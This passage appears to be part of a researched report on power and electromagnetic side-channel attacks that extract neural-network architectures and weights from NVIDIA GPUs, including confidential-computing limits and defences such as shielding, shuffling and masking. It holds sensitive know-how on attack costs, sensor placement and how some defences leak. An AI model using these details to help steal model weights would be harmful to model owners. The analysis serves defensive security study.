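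NVIDIA could also encrypt the GPU's memory, as CPU makers do with main memory. This would help against an attacker who opened the chip's package and tapped the connections to the memory. It would also scramble the values on those connections, so the number of bits set there would no longer depend on the weights. But the GPU would have to decrypt each weight before using it, so the partial sums in its registers would be the same as without encryption. It would also read its memory at much the same times, so an antenna could probably still pick up the timing of the layers.

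### Basic and sophisticated physical attacks

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's confidential mode is designed to resist software attacks, attacks on the encryption, attempts to replay old data and "basic physical attacks." They list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, along with denial of service, such as an operator cutting the GPU's power.

The white paper gives "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory" as an example of a basic attack. An interposer is a device that an attacker inserts into a connection to copy the signals passing through it. The white paper does not define a sophisticated attack or give an example of one. The first edition, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), contains the same two lists, so NVIDIA has excluded these attacks since its first confidential GPU.

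Gu and colleagues' own example is opening the package to probe the connections or memory inside, which they consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. They otherwise assume an attacker with considerable physical access, who can record traffic, replace the GPU's firmware or remove the GPU from the server.

Passive measurement fits neither category well. A magnetic sensor on a power cable does not tap a data connection, but it is cheap and cannot damage the chip, so using one is hardly a sophisticated attack. The near-field attacks on weights are closer to sophisticated. The classification matters little in practice, because the white paper describes no countermeasure against measuring power or radiation. But a customer who reads that basic physical attacks are in scope could easily assume that these include a sensor on a power cable.

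### Another meaning of "side channel"

The white paper's section on side-channel attacks covers ways to extract information from the GPU through its own interfaces. It does not mention power draw or electromagnetic radiation.

The baseboard management controller is a small computer on the motherboard that lets technicians manage a server remotely. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks any path through which the controller could reach a customer's data and restricts the rest to "an anonymous card health-only level of detail". Nertney and Mandakolathur do not specify whether that detail includes the GPU's power readings, which Chaudhuri and colleagues used to identify models. Even if the GPU withheld them, an operator could still put a sensor on the power cable.

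Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface, and the GPU's performance counters. These counters record events inside the chip to help programmers find out why a program is slow, and an attacker could use them to infer some of the same information about the GPU's activity that an antenna picks up. Disabling them prevents this, but it would not have stopped the ModelSpy attack, which needed the counters only on the attacker's own computer.

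Research on confidential computing often uses the term in this narrower sense. Forough and colleagues define side-channel resistance as resilience to leaks through timing, caches, buses, page faults and "related microarchitectural signals". A system could meet this definition and still reveal a neural network's layers to someone who records the GPU's electromagnetic emissions with an antenna.

Gu and colleagues mention electromagnetic side channels in their survey of attacks on GPU hardware. They write that attacks in this group typically assume an attacker who shares an execution environment with the victim and has direct access to the GPU, and they conclude that such attacks become particularly serious if someone breaks into the confidential virtual machine. This reasoning does not apply to the antenna attacks of Liang, Xiao and their colleagues, who read a network's layers without running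 any software on the victim's computer.

### Attestation and the passive listener

Attestation gives a customer good reason to believe that a GPU is genuine and correctly configured. Each GPU leaves the factory with a secret key, from which it derives the key that signs its attestation reports. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, an H100's report covers security settings fixed during manufacturing, signatures of the firmware and driver software, the state of the firewalls and debugging interfaces, and the confidential mode in use. If an operator replaced the firmware or switched on the performance counters, the report would change and the customer could refuse to send the weights.

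None of the values in the attestation report describes the GPU's surroundings, so a coil around the power cable or an antenna on the other side of a wall would not change the report. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, but repeating it every minute would not help, because the report would be the same with or without a listener.

Physical access can also undermine the signature. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published a standard for releasing a model's weights only to approved hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip. A passive listener measuring the GPU's calculations does not need that key and can let the genuine GPU attest as usual.

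### Blackwell and Rubin

Newer GPU generations encrypt more of the connections between chips. On Hopper servers that give all eight GPUs to one customer, traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, is unencrypted, whereas Blackwell encrypts it. With a suitable CPU, Blackwell can also encrypt data directly on the PCIe link, which makes transfers faster because the weights no longer pass through a bounce buffer. But the GPU still has to decrypt the weights before it calculates with them.

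Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a system of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that form a single security domain. VentureBeat sums up the method as "encrypting every bus", meaning every connection that carries data between components. The arithmetic takes place inside those components.

NVIDIA goes further on its product page and promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states". The page does not explain what this means for registers. It could reasonably mean that firewalls stop other software from reading them, as firewalls already do for most of the H100's control registers. The promise would cover the attacks on weights only if NVIDIA had also made bit flips in the GPU's registers independent of the data, and the page describes no such change.

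Both editions of the white paper also mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this phrase is poor evidence that Blackwell GPUs keep their memory encrypted. The 2023 edition covered only the H100, whose memory holds unencrypted data.

### Is the exclusion reasonable?

One argument for excluding these attacks is that data centres are guarded. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry and vetted technicians as part of a trustworthy system. An attacker without permission to enter would have to measure from outside the building or bribe someone who works there.

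The attacks on weights are also resource-intensive and incomplete, and they require known inputs. Confidential computing makes known inputs harder to get because it hides other users' prompts from the operator, who would have to submit millions of their own. This obstacle does not exist when the operator is also the customer using the model.

Finally, NVIDIA would find it difficult to promise full protection against these attacks. It can show that nobody can read the data on an encrypted link without the key, but how much an attacker can learn from a GPU's radiation depends on their equipment and patience. A company that included such attacks in its threat model would have to assume limits on the attacker's equipment and time, and a better-equipped attacker might still succeed. Openly excluding these attacks is more honest than offering a guarantee that nobody can test.

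The main argument against the exclusion is that NVIDIA offers confidential computing as protection from the operator. The company promises on its product page to safeguard data "even from the host infrastructure provider". Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud advertised security "Even When Processing on Computers You Do Not Own". But the operator decides who may enter the building, hires the guards and vets the technicians, so a customer who relies on these measures is trusting the operator.

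NVIDIA could reply that it means protection from the operator's software. Its glossary entry, *What Is Confidential Computing?*, supports this reading, because it promises that administrators "with full system privileges" cannot access the data or models, and such privileges apply to software. Other statements are harder to defend this way. In an article also titled *What Is Confidential Computing?*, NVIDIA recommends the technology to shops and telecom companies for protecting personal information "in locations where physical access to the computer is possible". In a blog post about the H100, it lists side-channel and physical attacks among the risks that remain with ordinary virtual machines, then presents confidential computing as the solution for data in use. Someone who had not read the white paper could conclude that confidential computing stops both kinds of attack.

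Companies that rent out NVIDIA's GPUs sometimes promise more. Vast.ai's *Absolute Security with NVIDIA Confidential Computing* claims that the H100 blocks "even anyone with physical access to the infrastructure" from viewing an AI application or its data. The white paper supports this claim for attacks that tap the PCIe link, but not for physical attacks in general.

The question matters more as developers place valuable models in other companies' buildings. In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading models run them on dedicated servers at cloud providers and other companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer controls the server's software, and NVIDIA describes the provider as outside the trusted boundary, but the provider still has the hardware in its own building. OPAQUE's standard is for a similar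 situation, in which customers insist on running a developer's model on infrastructure they control. OPAQUE says it aims to protect the model from the customer, who may have both physical access to the GPU and a reason to copy the weights.

The exclusion is easier to justify for weights than for architectures. Nobody in the studies above extracted a weight from a data-centre GPU, but a cheap sensor or an antenna was enough to recover the layers of many networks on consumer cards. A developer who uses confidential computing on someone else's server therefore has good reason to worry that the operator could learn the model's architecture. This would do little harm for most published designs, but it could matter to a company that keeps its design secret.

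### NVIDIA's reply to the *BarraCUDA* researchers

Horvath and colleagues told NVIDIA that they had extracted weights from its Jetson boards. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. The researchers do not report that NVIDIA announced a change to the hardware.

NVIDIA's reply was about two boards without confidential computing, not about the H100 or its successors. But it is consistent with the white papers, because in both NVIDIA leaves it to others to keep attackers with measuring equipment away from the chip.

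How useful this advice is depends on who has the device. A factory can lock a Jetson board in a cabinet, but a company that sells products containing the board cannot control who has access to it after the sale. A company that rents a GPU from a data centre also cannot control physical access, because the operator decides who gets near the server.

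## What an attacker would need against a data-centre GPU

Almost all the experiments on neural networks used chips smaller than those in data centres. The exceptions are Gargiulo and Kulp, and later Kimpson, who distinguished training from other work on an H200 NVL. No one appears to have published an attack that recovered layers or weights from an A100, an H100 or a newer accelerator by measuring from outside the chip, but a search can miss such work, and an intelligence agency would have little reason to publish it. The difficulty of attacking a data-centre GPU therefore has to be estimated from what the attacks on smaller chips required.

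### The attacks side by side

| Study and target | Recovered | Position of the sensor | Inputs | Recordings | Main equipment and rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp: H200 NVL | Kind of work | Around the power cable | Any | One, of five seconds | Current probe and digitiser, thousands of dollars |
| Maia and colleagues: Titan V and GTX cards | Layers and dimensions | Millimetres from the power cable | Any, in large batches | One | Magnetic sensor, $3, plus a digitiser |
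| Liang and colleagues: RTX 2080 | Layers | 2 m away, card unmodified | Any | One | Antenna and radio receiver, thousands of dollars |
| Xiao and colleagues: five RTX cards | Layers and dimensions | Up to 6 m away, card unmodified | Any | One | Antenna and radio receiver, thousands of dollars |
| *BarraCUDA*: Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters | Beside the chip, heatsink removed | Known | Up to 20 million | Near-field probe and fast oscilloscope, tens of thousands of dollars |
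| *BarraCUDA*: Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters | Beside the chip, heatsink removed | Known, but chosen for most layers | Up to 3 million | As above |
| *Kraken*: Jetson Orin Nano | 288 weights | At the chip, heatsink removed | Chosen | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | As above |
| *Kraken*: RTX 4090 | Signs of three weights | 1 m away, behind glass | Known | 2 million | Antenna and a larger radio receiver, around $10,000 |

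Apart from the $3 sensor, the prices are orders of magnitude for new equipment. Used or rented instruments cost less.

Every attack in the table also needs a profiling device, which could cost more than the instruments when the target is a server. SoCal Linux Expo's *gpu security* (2026), a set of conference slides, prices one H100 at $30,000 to $40,000. If the victim's model runs on eight of them, the GPUs alone for an exact copy of the hardware would cost $240,000 to $320,000.

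Renting is cheaper, at $5 to $12 per GPU-hour according to the same slides, but a customer of an ordinary cloud provider cannot put a probe next to the GPU. Both H200 studies instead used a GPU with sensors attached, hosted by Amodo Design, a company that offers such machines for security research.

### What is known about leakage from server GPUs

The numbers in a calculation affect a server GPU's power draw. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found that the values in a matrix, their positions and how many were distinct all strongly affected an A100's power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* cites later experiments in which Gregersen and colleagues changed an A100's power draw by almost 40% by choosing different numbers, and repeated some of the tests on an H100.

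These experiments changed whole matrices, and the effect of a single weight would be hard to detect at the power cable. In a preliminary recording at 100 million samples per second, Gargiulo and Kulp found that the H200's current fluctuated mostly below 1 MHz. One cycle at 1 MHz lasts as long as 2,000 cycles of a 2 GHz processor clock, so the brief effect of one register update would largely disappear unless it repeated over many clock cycles. An attacker who wanted to follow individual updates would have to measure much closer to the chip.

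Researchers have started to build equipment for side-channel attacks on data-centre GPUs. *Gabriel Kulp*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, describes one such GPU with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. The project's aims include recovering prompts, answers and weights, but the profile reports no results.

### More than a hundred SMs

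In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expect their attack to extend to desktop and data-centre GPUs, but to require more resources. The attacker would have to locate the SMs on the chip and scan each one for useful activity, so the resources needed would rise with the number of SMs. An H100 has 114 or 132 SMs, depending on the version, compared with one on the Jetson Nano and eight on the Orin Nano. If a very large network kept all the SMs busy, the attacker might need several probes recording in parallel.

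The number of probes needed also depends on how the program divides the work. One probe could in principle have been enough for *Kraken*'s small network, but Horvath and colleagues expect an attacker would have to probe more SMs for larger models.

A single sensor farther from the chip would pick up all the SMs together, but with more noise. If it picked up 132 SMs equally, only one of them was using the target weight, and the SMs' activity was independent and caused nearly all the noise, the noise variance would be 132 times that of one SM. The attack would then need 132 times as many traces, so one that took 300,000 traces on a single SM would take about 40 million. The increase would be smaller if many SMs used the same weight at once and the attacker could predict their combined activity.

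### Cooling, packaging and clocks

Removing the heatsink from a Jetson board is fairly harmless, because the board uses only about ten watts and an external fan can cool it. A data-centre GPU uses several hundred watts, and a large heatsink or a liquid-cooled plate covers the chip. Without its heatsink, even an RTX 4090 could overheat and shut down, and Horvath and colleagues warn that this might expose the attack. To attack a server, an attacker would probably need a custom cooler that leaves room for a probe.

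Measuring from the underside of the board might avoid this. Alhalawani and colleagues identified words this way on a Raspberry Pi. On a data-centre GPU, however, a probe there would be farther from the SMs and would probably pick up signals from many of them at once.

The H100's packaging may also weaken the signal that reaches an antenna. On a consumer graphics card, the memory chips sit on the circuit board, centimetres from the GPU. An H100 has its memory in the same package as the processor, with connections only millimetres long. Shorter connections generally radiate less, so the memory signal that revealed layers on the RTX 2080 could be much weaker on an H100, though confirming this would require measuring the H100's emissions.

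Clock speed is less of a problem. At 2 GHz, the sampling rate required for the Jetson Nano would rise from 5 billion to about 11 billion samples per second, which is still below the 20 billion that the oscilloscope in *Kraken* took.

Changes in clock speed would cause more trouble. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports that the A100 in an experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues did 19.4 trillion operations per second with fixed numbers but only 18.6 trillion with random ones, which brought it close to its power limit. With this 4% difference, two traces that start together are 400 clock cycles apart after 10,000 cycles. The speed would vary much less between random inputs than between random and fixed ones, but a shift of more than a few cycles is enough to defeat an attack on weights. The problem may not arise below the power limit. Gregersen and colleagues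 chose a matrix size that avoided it, and their average running times stayed the same to within microseconds.

### Many GPUs and many users

A server often contains eight GPUs and sits in a rack with other servers. A nearby antenna would receive signals from many GPUs of the same model, perhaps all running the same neural network.

Large models also run on several GPUs, and developers can split a model between them in two ways. If each GPU computes different layers, the GPUs' signals overlap at the antenna and may come from different users' prompts. If each GPU computes a slice of every layer, the GPUs move from layer to layer together. The boundaries between layers could then be easier to detect, but each layer would finish sooner than on a single GPU. To estimate a layer's dimensions correctly from its duration, an attacker would need to know how many GPUs share the work.

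Both arrangements make it harder to steal all the weights, because a probe at one GPU can pick up only that GPU's share. The attacker would have to repeat the attack on the others or install probes on all of them at once.

Batching hinders an attacker most when they are an ordinary user, because their inputs may be processed together with other users' inputs. In *Kraken*'s near-field attack, a Tensor Core multiplied each weight by 16 inputs at once, and the attacker knew all 16. If 15 of them came from other users, the attacker could predict only one of the 16 results. By the same reasoning that explains the advantage of *Kraken*'s warp-level model, the correlation would be about a quarter as strong, and the attack would need about 16 times as many traces. An operator who can run the model on their own inputs would still know all 16.

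Recording and aligning traces takes longer with batches, even known ones. On the Orin Nano, it took Horvath and colleagues two days with one image at a time and five days with batches of 16. A large GPU is also more likely than the one in a Jetson to run several programs at once, which would add noise.

An attacker who wants text instead of weights could exploit the mixture-of-experts design of many large models. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The research project proposed in the MATS profile would observe which experts a GPU uses and use that to guess the tokens. The attacker would have to recognise a pattern of activity instead of individual numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed text from the choice of experts, but an attacker using an outside sensor on a server would first have to detect that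 choice.

### Sixty years for a small network

In *BarraCUDA*, the calculation for each 16-bit weight took up to six minutes on one graphics card. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so a complete extraction at that speed would take

5.3 million × 6 minutes = 31.8 million minutes ≈ 60 years.

The same calculation gives about 11,400 years for a billion weights. An attacker who divided the work among 1,000 cards would need 22 days for EfficientNet-B0 and about 11.4 years for a billion weights.

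Dividing the work would not reduce the total cost. At the 12 to 14 cents per card-hour implied by the researchers' estimate, extracting a billion weights would cost $12 million to $14 million, and a trillion $12 billion to $14 billion. Training a new model would cost up to tens of millions of dollars, far less than extracting a trillion weights.

Like the researchers' estimate, this calculation leaves out recording and preparation. It also assumes that the attacker can guess each weight separately, which Tensor Cores often prevent, and that errors in early layers do not spoil the recovery of later ones.

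A better program could make the calculation much faster. Each 8-bit weight on the Orin Nano still took five minutes, although it had only 256 possible values instead of 35,330 and needed fewer traces. Much of the time may therefore have gone into reading the traces rather than testing guesses. A program that read the traces once and tested many weights against them would avoid most of that reading. Newer GPUs are also faster than the RTX 3080 the researchers used, and *Kraken*'s methods can reduce the number of traces.

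Recording and storing the traces could then become the bottleneck. On the Jetson Nano, a trace of the first layer contained 400,000 samples, so 20 million complete traces would fill 8 terabytes at one byte per sample. If a large model took 10 milliseconds to produce a token, one trace at 10 billion samples per second would contain 100 million samples, and a million such traces would fill 100 terabytes per probe.

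### Who could get close enough

The operator's staff have the best access. They can open a server, attach a sensor and come back for it later, and they may be able to run the model on chosen inputs. A technician could explain a small sensor on a power cable more easily than a GPU with its cooler removed and an oscilloscope beside it. Weeks of recording would take an expensive server out of normal service, so extracting the model's weights would probably require several employees or the company itself to cooperate.

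Maintenance workers have less time, but enough for an attack that recovers a network's layers. Xiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who poses as a maintenance worker and walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office with the antenna in a backpack. They took 0.12 seconds on average to record one run. In a server room, however, many more GPUs would be emitting signals at once.

Someone in the supply chain could install a sensor before the server reaches its owner. The sensor used by Maia and colleagues took 47,000 readings per second, which amounts to less than 100 kilobytes of data per second. A small hidden device could store or transmit that much. An oscilloscope that takes 20 billion samples per second produces at least 20 gigabytes per second. A hidden sensor could therefore plausibly reveal a model's architecture but not, with current methods, its weights.

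In a shared facility, another company may have a rack within a few metres of the victim's. That company can leave an antenna running for months, though metal cabinets and other customers' GPUs would interfere with the signal.

An attacker may share the victim's GPU, because NVIDIA lets operators divide one among several customers. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an experiment on an A100 in which an ordinary program read the whole GPU's power draw while the victim's model ran in a separate partition. The aim was to recover private content that the model had retained. These readings come from the GPU's own software and are much slower than an external probe's, but the attacker needs no physical access. After Chaudhuri and colleagues identified models from such readings, NVIDIA recommended disabling the readings on divided GPUs and in confidential computing.

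A state that seizes a server can take it to a laboratory and has unlimited time to study it. But a side-channel attack works only while the model is running, and the GPU's memory loses the weights when the power goes off. If the stored copy of the weights is encrypted and the key comes from the owner's remote service, the owner can prevent the state from reloading them by withholding the key.

### Copying the file instead

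RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks attackers in five levels. The first is amateurs, the second is professional hackers who act opportunistically, and the third is criminal groups and insiders. The fourth is routine operations by leading state hacking groups, and the fifth is the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Identifying a network's layers from measurements at a power cable requires access more than money, so a single insider could attempt it. Extracting a large model's weights from an H100 would require a level-five attacker, if it is possible at all.

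Such an attacker would usually find it easier to copy the stored weights. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 2 terabytes, which fit on one portable drive, and copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. The copy is exact, and the attacker does not need to know the inputs or find out when each weight leaks.

Measuring the GPU makes sense mainly when the attacker cannot read the weight file, as with confidential computing. Even then, the encryption key may be a better target than the weights. The key for the link to an H100 has 256 bits, as many as sixteen 16-bit weights, and an attacker who had recorded the encrypted traffic could use it to decrypt the whole model. Luo and colleagues recovered an AES key from a GPU's power draw in 2015, but that GPU ran the cipher as an ordinary program. None of the experiments in the table tested whether the circuits that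 decrypt data on an H100 leak their keys.

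## Shielding, noise and changes to the computation

A defence can weaken the signal before it reaches the attacker's sensor, obscure it with noise, or change the arithmetic so that the attacker can no longer predict the signal. The researchers who attacked GPUs proposed defences of all three kinds, but the only one they deliberately tested was radio interference from an ordinary Wi-Fi access point. Most of the evidence on the other defences comes from microcontrollers and FPGAs.

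### Metal, filters and distance

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues write that metal shielding would solve far-field leakage without changing the computation. They don't say how much shielding it would take, and none of the antenna studies reports testing a purpose-built metal enclosure. An ordinary computer case is not enough, since ModelSpy detected the network's layers with an antenna outside the case.

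ModelSpy's 6 m range gives a rough idea of how much shielding a GPU would need. Every 20 decibels of shielding reduces a wave's strength tenfold. In the far field, a wave's strength is inversely proportional to distance. If the GPU's signal behaves this way, a 20-decibel shield would cut ModelSpy's range to about 60 cm, and a 40-decibel shield would cut it to about 6 cm. Gaps for air and cables would weaken the shield, and an attacker could regain some range with a better antenna.

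Shielding does little against someone who can open the enclosure and hold a probe to the chip, as in the attacks on weights. It also leaves the power cable exposed where it enters the enclosure, but an owner can put a filter there to smooth the current. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that military and industrial equipment commonly uses both shields and filters. Shields and filters take up space and cost money but hardly slow the computation.

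A filter removes fast fluctuations more easily than slow ones. If a GPU's power draw rises by 200 watts for 10 milliseconds, the filter has to supply the extra 2 joules to keep the current in the cable steady. On a 12-volt line whose voltage may drop by 10%, this requires a capacitor of about 0.15 farads. A rise lasting only a microsecond requires about 15 millionths of a farad. A filter of moderate size could therefore hide brief changes but not the slower patterns that distinguish training from inference. An attacker who can reach the cable between the filter and the GPU would see both.

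Guards and fences work by keeping the sensor away, but ModelSpy's dish antenna had a longer range than its standard one, so a distance that is safe against one antenna may not be safe against another.

### Why averaging defeats noise

Noise makes an attack slower, but an attacker who can repeat the measurement can usually overcome it. Suppose a secret value changes the signal by d on average, and the noise has an amplitude of σ. Averaging N traces reduces the noise to σ/√N, so the number of traces needed to detect the change grows as

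N ∝ (σ / d)²

Doubling the noise amplitude therefore requires four times as many traces. For *BarraCUDA*'s attack on the Orin Nano, twice the noise would raise the average from 300,000 traces per weight to 1.2 million, and ten times the noise would raise it to 30 million. Recording 30 million traces would take ten days at the original speed of about 3 million a day.

The noise power a defender must add also rises steeply. Because the variances of independent noise sources add up, doubling the total noise amplitude requires added noise with three times the power of the existing noise, and a tenfold increase requires 99 times the power. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a design that generates noise with a ring oscillator, a loop of circuits that switches continuously, and they list higher energy use as the main drawback of such defences.

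Extra work on the GPU also adds little noise. The larger batch in *BarraCUDA* raised the number of traces needed to at most 500,000. By the formula above, this corresponds to about 30% more noise at the moment of the leak, if the signal stayed the same.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can repeat the measurement, as when extracting weights. If a user submits a prompt only once, the attacker has no repeated measurements to average, so noise could protect prompts much better than weights. The noise has to be random and overlap with the signal, because an attacker can filter out a steady tone.

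### Interference and dummy networks

Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming as a defence against ModelSpy. Their evidence is that a Wi-Fi access point cut the share of correctly labelled readings to 88.4% at 1 m from the computer, though it made little difference at 2 m. A purpose-built jammer could be stronger, but it would have to cover the whole 5 to 6 GHz range, which would disrupt Wi-Fi. It would also not affect signals outside that range, such as the 1.7 GHz signal that Liang and colleagues used to read layers.

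The test may overstate the protection, because Xiao and colleagues used the same trained system in every condition and did not adapt it to the access point. Training on recordings that include the interference might restore some of the lost accuracy.

They also suggest running dummy networks on the GPU alongside the real one so that the signals overlap, but they did not test this against ModelSpy. As evidence that the method works, they cite *MagTracer*, their earlier work on detecting cryptocurrency mining, but hiding a network's layers is a different task. If the dummy networks changed from run to run while the real one stayed the same, an attacker who could align the recordings might average the dummies away. Xiao and colleagues point out that the dummies also use computing time the owner could otherwise sell.

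The press release from AlphaGalileo credits the team with "realistic protection methods", which overstates the work. The paper discusses both methods in one paragraph, and the team tested one of them only with a Wi-Fi access point.

### Starting a sum with the bias

A small change to the program could make the first weight of each kernel harder to recover. Horvath and colleagues propose starting the running total with the bias b instead of zero, so that the first partial sum becomes

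s₁ = b + w₁x₁

The attacker then has to guess b and w₁ together. Each has 16 bits, so the search grows from 2¹⁶ to 2³² combinations. If both numbers lie between −5 and 5, there are 35,330² pairs, or about 1.2 billion. One RTX 3080 at *BarraCUDA*'s speed would need four to five months to test them, compared with five or six minutes for a single weight.

The attacker faces this delay only once per kernel, because after finding the first pair they can recover the remaining weights as before. A company or state with 1,000 such cards would finish the search in three or four hours. But the defence should add almost no overhead, since the GPU has to add the bias anyway.

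The defence does not work for the 8-bit programs on the Orin Nano. Their partial sums are integers, but their biases are 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the program cannot put a bias into the register at the start. It also has no effect on layers without biases, including the original convolutional layers of EfficientNet-B0. Horvath and colleagues did not test the defence on either board.

### Shuffling the multiplications

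A neuron can add up its products in any order and get the same result, apart from small rounding errors, so a program can choose a new random order for every run. Horvath and colleagues propose this technique, called shuffling, for GPUs in both *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*.

Suppose a kernel has nine weights, and shuffling makes each multiplication equally likely to happen at any of nine moments. The target weight is then present at a given moment in only one trace out of nine. The correlation falls to a ninth, so the attack needs 9² = 81 times as many traces. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) gives the same rule for p positions, where the number of traces grows by a factor of p². An attack that needs 300,000 traces without shuffling would need about 24 million with it.

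An attacker could add up the signal from all nine moments, which would keep the weight's whole contribution, increase the noise only √9 = 3 times and reduce the factor from 81 to 9. However, shuffling also changes the partial sums, so the attacker no longer knows which products the register already contains and cannot predict which bits will flip. The first product avoids this problem because the register starts at zero, but an attacker who uses only that moment faces the full factor of 81.

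Shuffling works only if the order stays secret, but the usual method, the Fisher-Yates algorithm, leaks it. The algorithm goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. It makes each choice by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder, which an attacker can infer from the power draw of the division. The attacker can then put the pieces of each trace back in their original order. *BlackJack* (2023) avoids this leak by shuffling in hardware.

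Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, repaired the software version instead. Their program multiplies the random number by a secret value before the division, then removes that value without using division. In their test on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller, correlation analysis failed to recover the weights. The repair added 4% to the time of the original shuffling method for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% for 1,000 neurons. These figures exclude the time added by shuffling itself.

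Puškáč and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker would need about 47 million traces for a shuffled network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, which they call impractical. At the speed of *BarraCUDA*'s recordings on the Jetson Nano, however, collecting that many would take 24 days, which would be feasible for an attacker with the device in a laboratory.

Another defence from 2025, MACPruning, randomly skips multiplications that matter little to the network's accuracy. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) built their own version on a Cortex-M4 because its inventors had not released theirs. Important, unimportant and skipped multiplications left patterns of different shapes and lengths in the power trace. The researchers kept only the segments for important multiplications, joined them and applied correlation analysis. They targeted the first eight weights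 of each neuron and recovered 96% of the important ones. They argue that removing the visible differences would not be enough, because the program still processes the important inputs every time.

Some newer processor designs include built-in defences. *ShuffleV* (2025) is a defence for microprocessors against electromagnetic attacks, and *PermuteV* (2025) is a processor core for running neural networks on small devices, but neither is a GPU. On a Tensor Core, changing the order of products within one instruction would give no protection, because the hardware adds them in a single step. The program would instead have to move weights between instructions in every run, which could slow down memory access.

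### Splitting numbers into random shares

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019), in *MaskedNet*, built a circuit that masks each input x by splitting it into two shares, a fresh random number r and the difference x − r, and calculating with each share separately. The weighted sum still comes out right because

w · r + w · (x − r) = w · x

Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 2 and receives inputs 7 and 4. The circuit draws the random numbers 12 and 1, so it splits 7 into the shares 12 and −5, and 4 into the shares 1 and 3.

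| | First input | Second input | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 12 | 1 | 3 × 12 + 2 × 1 = 38 |
| Remaining shares | −5 | 3 | 3 × (−5) + 2 × 3 = −9 |
| Original inputs | 7 | 4 | 3 × 7 + 2 × 4 = 29 |

The two share sums add up to 29, the correct result. In the next run, the same inputs produce different shares. An attacker who knows the inputs 7 and 4 does not know the numbers in the registers, so they cannot use a guess of the weights to predict which bits will flip.

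The activation function is harder to protect. ReLU's output depends on whether the total is positive, but here one share sum is positive and the other negative, and adding them would expose the total. Dubey and colleagues used a network whose activation function outputs only the sign. Their circuit works bit by bit to compute the sign, using fresh random bits to hide each intermediate result.

The sign of a share can also leak. Ciphers usually wrap numbers around at a fixed limit, which makes the shares look completely random, but the difference x − r in a neural network does not wrap around. If x is an 8-bit number above 128, the difference is positive about 75% of the time, so its sign reveals information about x. Dubey and colleagues calculated the sign bit with balanced logic, which computes each value together with its opposite to keep the number of switching circuits constant. They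 could still detect the bit's value after 40,000 traces.

### What masking costs and how well it works

*MaskedNet* ran on an FPGA at 24 MHz. Correlation analysis succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but still failed after 100,000 with them switched on. An attack on the squared signal then succeeded after about 3,700 traces. The square depends on how the leaks from the two shares of each number combine, so it can reveal the secret even when the average signal does not. Splitting each number into more shares would make this attack harder but would add overhead.

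Masking increased the time for one image from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, a factor of 2.3. The number of lookup tables, the basic building blocks of an FPGA, rose from 20,296 to 55,508, a factor of 2.7. (The paper's abstract gives 2.8 for time and 2.3 for area, apparently the wrong way round.)

*BoMaNet* (2020) masks every operation in a neural network on an FPGA and was tested with 2 million traces. Puškáč and colleagues report that it takes 3.5 times as long as an unprotected design and uses 5.9 times the area. They also report that other researchers broke a later, more efficient masked design by exploiting the effect of heat on its power draw.

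No one appears to have published a test of masked inference on a GPU, though such work is easy to miss. Horvath and colleagues propose masking but expect it to slow the computation, which could be a problem for real-time systems. The FPGA figures are a poor guide to the slowdown on a GPU. When a GPU generates text for one user, it spends much of its time loading weights, and it could use each loaded weight for both shares, as it does for a batch of two prompts. The matrix multiplications might then take well under twice as long. But if the GPU processed both shares at once, a probe would pick up their combined signal, which an attack on the squared signal needs.

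GPU number formats also complicate masking. Subtracting an 8-bit mask from an 8-bit input can give a nine-bit result, which is too large for an 8-bit instruction. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, a large mask can erase a small input. If the input is 0.001 and the mask is 12, the other share should be −11.999, but the GPU rounds it to −12 and the two shares add up to zero. A smaller mask would preserve the input but hide it less well.

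Masking would also leave the architecture exposed, because the GPU would still run the layers in order. An owner who wants to protect both the weights and the architecture would have to combine masking with a shield or another defence that hides the GPU's overall activity.
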